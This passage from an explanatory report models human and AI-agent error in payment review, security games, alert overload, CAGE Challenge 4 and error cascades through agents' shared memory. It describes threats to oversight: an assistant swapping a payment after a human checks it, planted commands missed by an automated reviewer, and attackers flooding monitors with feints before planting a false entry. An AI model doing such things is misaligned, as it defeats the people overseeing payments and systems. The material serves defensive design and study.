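| High | 1/2 | 0.850 | 0.595 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

With high dependence, about 60 per cent of tampered payments get past both reviewers. With complete dependence, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. If one payment in 1,000 is tampered with, the chance of losing at least one payment in the next 1,000 is about 50 per cent with one reviewer, 39 per cent with two independent reviewers and 45 per cent with two highly dependent ones.

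Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives a rough idea of w when a person reviews the same actions as a model. The testers allowed 86 per cent of all the dangerous commands, but about 95 per cent of those that auto mode missed. That gives a w of about 0.6, slightly above THERP's "high" level. The estimate depends on only six refusals, so the true value could be much lower or higher.

Software can also use probabilities to decide whom to ask for help. In *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026), a rescue robot finds an injured person during an evacuation and must choose between asking a nearby survivor and calling a professional. The program estimates how likely the survivor is to help. It then looks for the strategy that minimizes the expected value of a quantity such as time, while meeting a safety requirement with at least a chosen probability. A payment system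 could use the same method to decide which transfers need a second reviewer.

The safety guarantee holds only if the assumptions in the model are true. The firm might require that two reviewers together miss no more than half of tampered payments. They would meet this requirement with zero dependence but narrowly fail it with low dependence. An analyst has to choose between the two levels largely by judgement, so the calculation can look more precise than the evidence justifies.

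### Unlisted errors

A proof covers only the errors and events that the model includes. Bolton's group and Quamara and Viganò both use methods that leave out timing errors, such as acting too late. In a later paper, Bolton writes that each existing way of generating errors predicts some kinds and misses others.

The payment model has a similar gap because it assumes that a proposal can't change once Ruth has seen it. If the assistant can replace A with B after she compares the number but before she clicks, the property fails even though she checks every payment carefully. An analyst who hadn't thought of this replacement would have a valid proof about the model, but the system would still be unsafe. The bank can prevent the replacement by accepting an approval only for the exact account and amount that Ruth saw.

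Wang and Pinto explain that people are harder to model than the rest of a system because psychological and social influences on them are difficult to write down precisely. Engineers can describe the machines because they design them, and they can usually model the surroundings from knowledge of the field. The reasons Ruth skips a check may not matter for a proof, as long as the model lets her skip it. Her reasons matter more when an analyst has to decide which combinations of errors to include.

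### Too many states

The number of states grows quickly as analysts add detail, a problem known as state explosion. If ten payments are in progress and each can be in one of eight states, there are 8¹⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Bolton and colleagues found that the number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors they allowed. Checking one very simple task with eight errors and 16 possible actions needed more than their computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

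They recommend starting with one error and allowing more until the results are useful or the analysis is too large for the computer to handle. In their example, one error was enough to reveal the dangerous design. A design that passes with four errors could still have a flaw that takes five to expose, though an accident that needs five separate mistakes may be unlikely.

Checking one payment at a time would avoid most of the growth if payments could not affect one another. In Ruth's firm they can, because a false entry made in the agents' shared memory file during one payment can change the next. The analyst could leave the agents' memory out of the proof by having the bank check each payment against details that only Ruth can enter.

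### Agents that change after the proof

A learning agent may behave differently next month, so a proof that relies on its good behaviour can go out of date. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours, and repeating a detailed analysis for each version would be difficult.

The payment proof still holds after retraining because it covers any account the assistant might propose. It would no longer apply if an update let the assistant do something outside the formal model, such as editing the list of suppliers' accounts. The firm should therefore repeat the check whenever it changes what an agent can access, even if the agent's behaviour looks the same.

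Ruth's behavior can also change. A proof that assumes she always compares the details no longer applies if she gets tired of comparing them and stops, and she may do so without anyone noticing. Having her enter the payment on a separate device removes the need for that assumption, but it takes her more time and makes the agent less convenient.

### Using a counterexample without a probability

Analysts often have no reliable figures for human error and may invent them, as critics can fairly object. But a counterexample can be useful without figures. Bolton and colleagues did not need to know how often operators press X instead of E to see that the radiation machine should not show its beam as ready at the wrong power. Their counterexample showed which condition to change, and they could rerun the check to confirm that the change worked.

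A large model may produce dozens of counterexamples, some too unlikely to be worth paying to fix. Acting on a counterexample without estimating its likelihood is easiest to justify when the remedy is cheap, as when the bank accepts each approval only once. Other remedies have a continuing cost, such as paying a second person to review every transfer. The firm can't tell whether that is worthwhile without estimating how often Ruth misses a false payment and how often the second reviewer would miss it too.

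## Games and simulations of many people and agents

How often Ruth misses a false payment depends partly on what other people do. An attacker who learns which transfers a second reviewer checks can send the money through transfers that reviewer doesn't check. An attacker can also set off so many false alarms that neither reviewer has enough time to check anything properly. Some models of these interactions are two-player games described by a formula, and others are simulated offices where dozens of invented employees work, fall for phishing emails and trigger alerts.

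### Committing to a defence

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it commits to how often it will protect each one. The attacker observes these frequencies and then picks a target. The defender uses the frequencies to choose at random which targets to guard each day, so the attacker can learn how often a target is guarded but not whether it will be guarded tomorrow. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Pita and colleagues on ARMOR, a system that used such a game at Los Angeles International Airport.

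Suppose Ruth's manager has time for one thorough check a day, either of supplier payments (A) or of customer refunds (B). A check stops any attack on that target. A thief gains 5,000 euros by attacking either target when it is unchecked. The firm loses 10,000 euros from a false supplier payment, because the real supplier stops deliveries, but only 2,000 from a false refund, because insurance covers the rest.

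Let x be the share of days on which the manager checks A. In thousands of euros, the thief can expect

U(A) = 5(1 − x) and U(B) = 5x

If a perfectly rational thief knows x, the share of days on which the manager checks A, the thief attacks B whenever x is above one half. The firm therefore does best by checking A on just over half of all days. The thief then attacks B, the manager misses the attack about half the time, and the firm loses about 1,000 euros per attack.

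This plan relies on the thief acting on a tiny difference. A slightly careless thief, or one who has misjudged x, would attack A about half the time. The firm's average loss would then be 0.5 × 5,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 3,000 euros.

Quantal response is a model of such imperfect opponents, who choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = e^(λU(i)) / Σ e^(λU(j))

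where the sum covers all the options. When λ is zero the thief chooses at random, and as λ grows the thief comes closer to perfect rationality. If the manager checks A on 60 per cent of days and λ is 1, the thief expects 2 from A and 3 from B, and attacks A with probability e²/(e² + e³), or 27 per cent.

| λ | Best share of days to check A (per cent) | Average loss with that plan (euros) | Average loss if the firm checks A just over half the time (euros) |
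|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 1,670 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 73 | 1,570 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 66 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Perfectly rational | just over 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The less reliable the thief's judgement, the more the firm should protect the target whose loss would cost it most. Overestimating the thief's rationality also costs the firm more than underestimating it. If the firm plans for a perfectly rational thief and meets one with λ = 1, it loses about 3,000 euros per attack instead of 1,570. If it plans for λ = 1 and meets a perfectly rational thief, it loses about 1,460 instead of 1,000.

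In laboratory games that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues reported in 2011, people played the attacker for small payments. Defences based on quantal response did better against them than defences that assumed perfect rationality. An AI attacker might warrant a higher λ, because it can rehearse against a copy of the defence thousands of times. But an agent can also be badly wrong. The agent in AISI's test, for example, spent a day and a half on a plan that could not have worked.

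### Rangers and poachers

The best field evidence comes from wildlife parks, where rangers can patrol only a small part of the land and poachers set wire snares in the rest. The program PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) combined a security game with a variant of the quantal response formula that gave separate weights to the chance of meeting a patrol, the animals a poacher might catch and the penalty.

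*Deploying PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program changed after its first tests in Africa in 2014. The early version did not properly account for terrain, so the researchers added features such as ridgelines, which determine where people can walk. Patrol teams in Southeast Asia then began to use the program regularly. The original model had lacked facts about the rangers' work that were unrelated to how rational poachers are.

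Later field tests used a different model of the poachers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues found that a set of decision trees predicted attacks in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park better than models similar to quantal response. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. During a one-month trial of their system, rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. In a five-month test that Gholami, Ford and colleagues reported the same year, rangers found more snares and snared animals where a newer model had predicted more snaring.

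These trials show that a model trained on past patrols can direct people to the right places. They are weaker evidence for quantal response, because another method had replaced it by then, and they don't show whether poaching fell. Snares also stay in the ground, where patrols can count them, but a firm with two frauds in ten years has far too few records to estimate its attackers' λ.

### False alarms as a weapon

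Attackers can also target the defender's attention. Huang and Zhu's *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) starts from an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so many requests that it can't serve real customers. In the informational version, the attacker sends feints, harmless attacks meant to set off alarms, until the people monitoring the alarms run out of attention. Huang and Zhu's *RADAMS* (2021) gives the example of an attacker at a nuclear power plant who keeps trying wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the reactor's temperature. The operators are too busy with the login alerts to respond to the temperature sensor.

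In one model, an operator inspects one alert at a time. A label gives the alert's source and apparent importance, but not whether the attack behind it is real. The operator may drop an unfinished inspection when a new alert appears. Stress increases as alerts pile up, and beyond a certain number of alerts the operator works less efficiently.

The mathematics is simplest for an operator who switches to every new alert. Let β be the average number of alerts per second and d the number of seconds an inspection takes. If alerts arrive at random, the operator finishes before the next one with probability e^(−βd). The system can allow more time by making the next m alerts inconspicuous, for example by muting them or showing them in a pale colour. The probability of finishing then becomes

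e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!]

(Huang and Zhu also multiply this by the chance that the operator can tell a feint from a real attack, a factor omitted here.) The operator finishes more of the inspections they start, but starts fewer. The table shows both effects when alerts arrive at a rate of one per inspection period (βd = 1) and two per inspection period (βd = 2).

| Alerts hidden after each one shown | Inspections finished, βd = 1 (per cent) | Share of all alerts resolved, βd = 1 (per cent) | Inspections finished, βd = 2 (per cent) | Share of all alerts resolved, βd = 2 (per cent) |
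|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 37 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 74 | 37 | 41 | 20 |
| 2 | 92 | 31 | 68 | 23 |
| 3 | 98 | 25 | 86 | 21 |

At the slower pace, hiding alerts never increases the share of alerts the operator resolves. At the faster pace, hiding two out of three alerts raises that share from 14 to 23 per cent. This fits Huang and Zhu's conclusion that some deliberate inattention can reduce risk. The result depends only on βd, so halving the time an inspection takes helps as much as halving the number of alerts.

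### Learning which alerts to hide

The designer of an alert screen usually knows neither the attacker's mix of feints nor how a particular operator copes with stress. Huang and Zhu let a program learn what to hide from the operator's results. They use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each kind of alert, s, and each number of alerts it could hide next, m, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, m) of the costs to come. After an inspection, it adds up the cost, k, sees the next kind of alert, s′, and updates the estimate:

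new Q(s, m) = (1 − α) Q(s, m) + α [k + γ × lowest Q(s′, m′)]

Here α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later costs. The program normally hides whatever number of alerts has the lowest estimated cost, but sometimes tries a random number in case that works better.

Huang and Zhu tested this in a simulated attack on an industrial control system. An alert without a complete response cost 300 dollars, and recognising a real attack earned 100 or 500 dollars. The best strategy cut the expected cost by 20 per cent (from 1,527 to 1,221 dollars) for one of four kinds of alert, and by about 16 per cent for the other three, compared with showing every alert normally.

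For all four kinds, hiding the next three alerts, the program's maximum, worked best. A fixed rule of hiding three would have done equally well. Learning would be more useful where the best number varies. When Huang and Zhu raised the penalty for an incomplete response, the best number for less important alerts fell in steps from three to none. The strategy gave no benefit when feints took few resources and made up more than 80 per cent of attacks, which is when an operator would need help most.

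These tests used simulated operators. Huang and Zhu chose the inspection times and the point at which the operator became overloaded, partly from earlier literature. They based the link between stress and efficiency on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which originated in a 1908 experiment on mice. The 20 per cent gain therefore depends on their equations, and a real control room might gain more, less or nothing.

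The program that hides alerts is a learning agent, so an attacker can mislead it. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, describe attacks that falsify the rewards, observations or commands of such a program. An attacker might also find out when the program hides alerts and time the real attack for those moments. Ruth's firm can avoid part of this problem because it can hold a payment until someone inspects it, whereas a reactor would keep heating up in the meantime.

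### The simulated staff of CAGE Challenge 4

Huang and Zhu simulated one person watching a screen, while TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* simulates the staff of a whole network. The challenge is a public competition from a defence research partnership of five countries. Five learning agents defend a fictional military base and its headquarters against attacking agents. Every machine has a simulated user, called a green agent, which at each step may work on the machine, contact a service elsewhere on the network, or do nothing.

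Whenever a user works or contacts a service, there is a 1 per cent chance of a false alert, set by the parameter `fp_detection_rate`. Local work can also let an attacker in, for example because the user has opened a phishing email. The parameter `phishing_error_rate` sets the probability of this, which TTCP's documentation describes only as "a small chance" and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) calls slight.

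A network with ten machines in each of its seven defended zones would have 70 users in those zones. If all of them acted at every step, they would cause up to 0.7 false alerts per step, or up to 350 over a full run of 500 steps.

The defenders can't respond to every alert by shutting machines down. Restoring a machine to a clean state prevents its user from working for five steps, and the team loses points for that. The usual penalty for failed local work is one point, but it rises to ten in an operational zone during that zone's active mission. According to CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, a tutorial for competitors, most of the score depends on how the defenders' choices affect users. This is sensible because it penalises a defence that blocks attacks by keeping everybody from working.

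The simulated users are much simpler than real staff. The tutorial lists only one type of user, with fixed error rates. An attacker can't wear users down with messages, gain their trust or frighten them. The challenge tests how well agents contain the effects of human error, but not how they might prevent someone from being deceived.

Even in this simple world, learned defences have obvious gaps. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues compared several training methods on the challenge in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*. Their agents generally responded more strongly once an attacker had gained deeper access, but often kept analysing a machine that the attacker already fully controlled. The researchers concluded that the learned strategies were not yet suitable for real deployment.

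The scores can also mislead. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, wanted to measure what a human supervisor adds to learned defenders, but first had to audit the benchmark. Its simulator silently discards any instruction sent to an agent that is still busy with its last action. If the instruction was to restore a machine, the team still loses a point. A supervisor could appear to make the defence worse just by sending instructions while an agent is busy.

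Rice and colleagues used a scripted rule, rather than a person, as the supervisor. When they held its instructions until the agents were free, the scores of two published defenders improved by about 25 and 28 points per run. For comparison, those defenders lost an average of about 190 and 130 points without supervision. The change also made three of the team's earlier findings about supervision shrink or disappear. If the supervisor had been a person, researchers who missed this timing fault might have blamed its effects on human error.

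### Staff who get tired and victims who talk

Agent-based models can make simulated people less uniform by giving each one their own rules. The many simulated people then interact, and the modeller observes how the whole group behaves. In *Unbelievable Agents for Large Scale Security Simulation*, Lin, Blythe and colleagues (2010) designed simulated employees who become tired and stressed as they work, which makes them more likely to ignore a warning or switch off security software to save time. Their acquaintances also affect whom they ask for help and whose requests they obey.

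In their example scenario, a dishonest employee waits for a colleague to go to lunch, logs in with a password from a sticky note and releases a worm that spreads by email. A company could use a model of this kind to compare policies, for example by testing whether a worm spreads less if staff know someone in the IT department well enough to report an odd email.

Lin and colleagues had only begun to build the design they presented, so they offer no figures on real staff. They also left some important abilities out of the first version, including learning from observation and influencing another person's beliefs. The model can represent an employee who obeys a fake IT technician because of a preset tendency, but without the second ability it cannot represent the conversation in which the technician persuades the employee.

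Language models can simulate social engineering conversations, producing plenty of examples for training a detector. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sides of more than 1,000 conversations. The attackers posed as recruiters, journalists or funding agencies and tried to obtain sensitive information from victims with different personality traits. The researchers also proposed a defence that takes the user's personality into account.

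Simulating victims with a language model is less suitable for finding out who is vulnerable. If a simulated victim with an agreeable personality gives away more, this may reflect how the model portrays agreeable people. To test the finding, researchers would have to measure agreeableness in real people and compare how they respond to the same approach.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, the study that describes people's "wavy" response to rare events, gave people and language models the same repeated choices. On average, the language models underweighted rare events much as people did, but they did so because they relied heavily on the most recent outcomes, and they showed no sign of the wavy response. A simulated Ruth could therefore approve about the right number of bad transfers in total but be careful or careless at the wrong times. A defender trained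 with this simulation would then learn to interrupt her at the wrong times.

Simulated attackers can be unrealistic too. He and colleagues found that attacks written by language models can be much weaker than attacks written by people working with fraud specialists. A simulation in which models play both sides could therefore make a weak defence look adequate.

### When one error leads to more than one

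Suppose that six agents read a mistaken entry in a shared memory. Each passes it on with probability 0.3 by writing a new entry based on it, and six more agents will read each of those. People catch a share c of the new entries before any agent reads them. On average, the number of new errors that each error produces is

R = 6 × 0.3 × (1 − c) = 1.8(1 − c)

If people catch 20 per cent of errors, R is 1.44 and the errors tend to multiply. From one initial error, the tenth round of copying would produce about 38 new errors on average. If people catch half, R is 0.9 and the errors die out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, including the first. The threshold is R = 1, where c, the share caught, is 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44 per cent.

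Even above the threshold, luck can end a cascade early. At c = 0.2, each of the six agents produces an uncaught error with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability q that the errors eventually die out satisfies

q = (0.76 + 0.24q)⁶

which gives q = 0.38. A cascade would therefore take off in 62 per cent of cases, if the agents fail independently. If all six run on the same model, they may instead all pass an error on (with probability 0.3) or all reject it. R is still 1.44, but the errors now die out 81 per cent of the time. The firm would see fewer cascades, and those that did start would tend to grow faster. Lin and colleagues noticed something similar with simulated staff. If they all use the same software in the same way, an attack that exploits one feature reaches either everybody or nobody.

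So far c has been constant, but people catch fewer errors when they are busy. Suppose Ruth takes 30 seconds to check an entry, catches 80 per cent of the errors when she finishes, and abandons her current check whenever a new alert arrives. Huang and Zhu's formula then gives c = 0.8e^(−βd), where βd is half the number of alerts per minute.

| Alerts per minute | Errors caught (per cent) | New errors per error (R) |
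|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.93 |
| 1.18 | 44 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 29 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.61 |

Increasing the alert rate from 0.5 to 1 a minute raises the expected total from about 3 errors to about 14. Above 1.18 alerts a minute, errors can multiply until there are no more agents to reach. An attacker could use feints to push Ruth past this rate and then plant a single false entry.

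The errors themselves may also push her past the threshold. Say she normally gets 0.9 alerts a minute, and each uncorrected error adds 0.1 because suppliers complain or accounts don't match. A single error raises the rate to 1.0, which is still below the threshold, and will probably die out. Three errors at the same time raise it to 1.2, which is above the threshold. Years of records containing only single errors would give the firm no warning of this.

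The calculation also helps to choose a remedy. If three agents read each entry instead of six, R is at most 0.9, so errors die out even if Ruth catches none of them. Requiring agents to check an entry's source would have the same effect if it halved their chance of passing on an error. Hiding alerts from Ruth does much less, since at two alerts a minute, hiding every second one leaves the share of errors she catches at 29 per cent.

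All the inputs here are invented. Agents do pick up what other agents leave behind, as some did in AISI's test, but that test gives no estimate of how often this happens. The firm could measure the rate by planting a harmless false entry, such as wrong opening hours for a fictional supplier, and counting the copies. It would also need to look for correlated errors and for entries that many more than six agents read. Changing the numbers would move the threshold but not remove it, so a model like this is better for comparing designs than for predicting when a real system will fail.

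### Training against the wrong people

If a simulation contains a wrong number, a defender trained in it learns behaviour that depends on that number. The error is then harder to find than it would be in a calculation, where someone can correct the wrong answer.

Suppose that an intruder controls 5 per cent of a firm's machines and triggers an alert on each of them in a quarter of steps. (TTCP uses the same probability for its attackers' stealthier scan.) If the simulated users in training trigger false alerts in 1 per cent of steps, an alert means an intruder 57 per cent of the time. If real staff trigger them in 5 per cent of steps, the figure is 21 per cent. A defender that learned to restore a machine after every alert would be right more often than not in training, but in the real office about four restorations in five would interrupt someone's work needlessly. Staff who keep losing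 work might then look for ways round the defender, which no simulated user in CAGE Challenge 4 does.

An experiment with a modified attacker suggests that such mismatches could lead to large losses. Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 so that it took control of machines faster and concentrated on doing damage. The losses of both published defenders grew about sixfold. The new attacker was more dangerous, which would have increased losses however the defenders had been trained, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), a study of defenders from an earlier CAGE challenge, also warns that real attackers may have different motives and aims from simulated ones.

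Making the simulated people more detailed only partly solves the problem. Lin and colleagues asked whether some simulations of people might look better but give worse results, because they come close to real behaviour but contain specific errors. A fluent language model playing a victim is a likely example, since its conversation can sound natural even if it yields to pressure at the wrong moments.

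Developers can train a defender against many kinds of simulated staff, and vary their error rates from run to run, so that it can't rely on any one kind. They can then test it on records from a real office and let it make suggestions there before it acts. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, so there is still time to do this. But records of alerts and logins won't cover everything, because if a caller persuades an employee to read out a password, the defender may see only an ordinary login.
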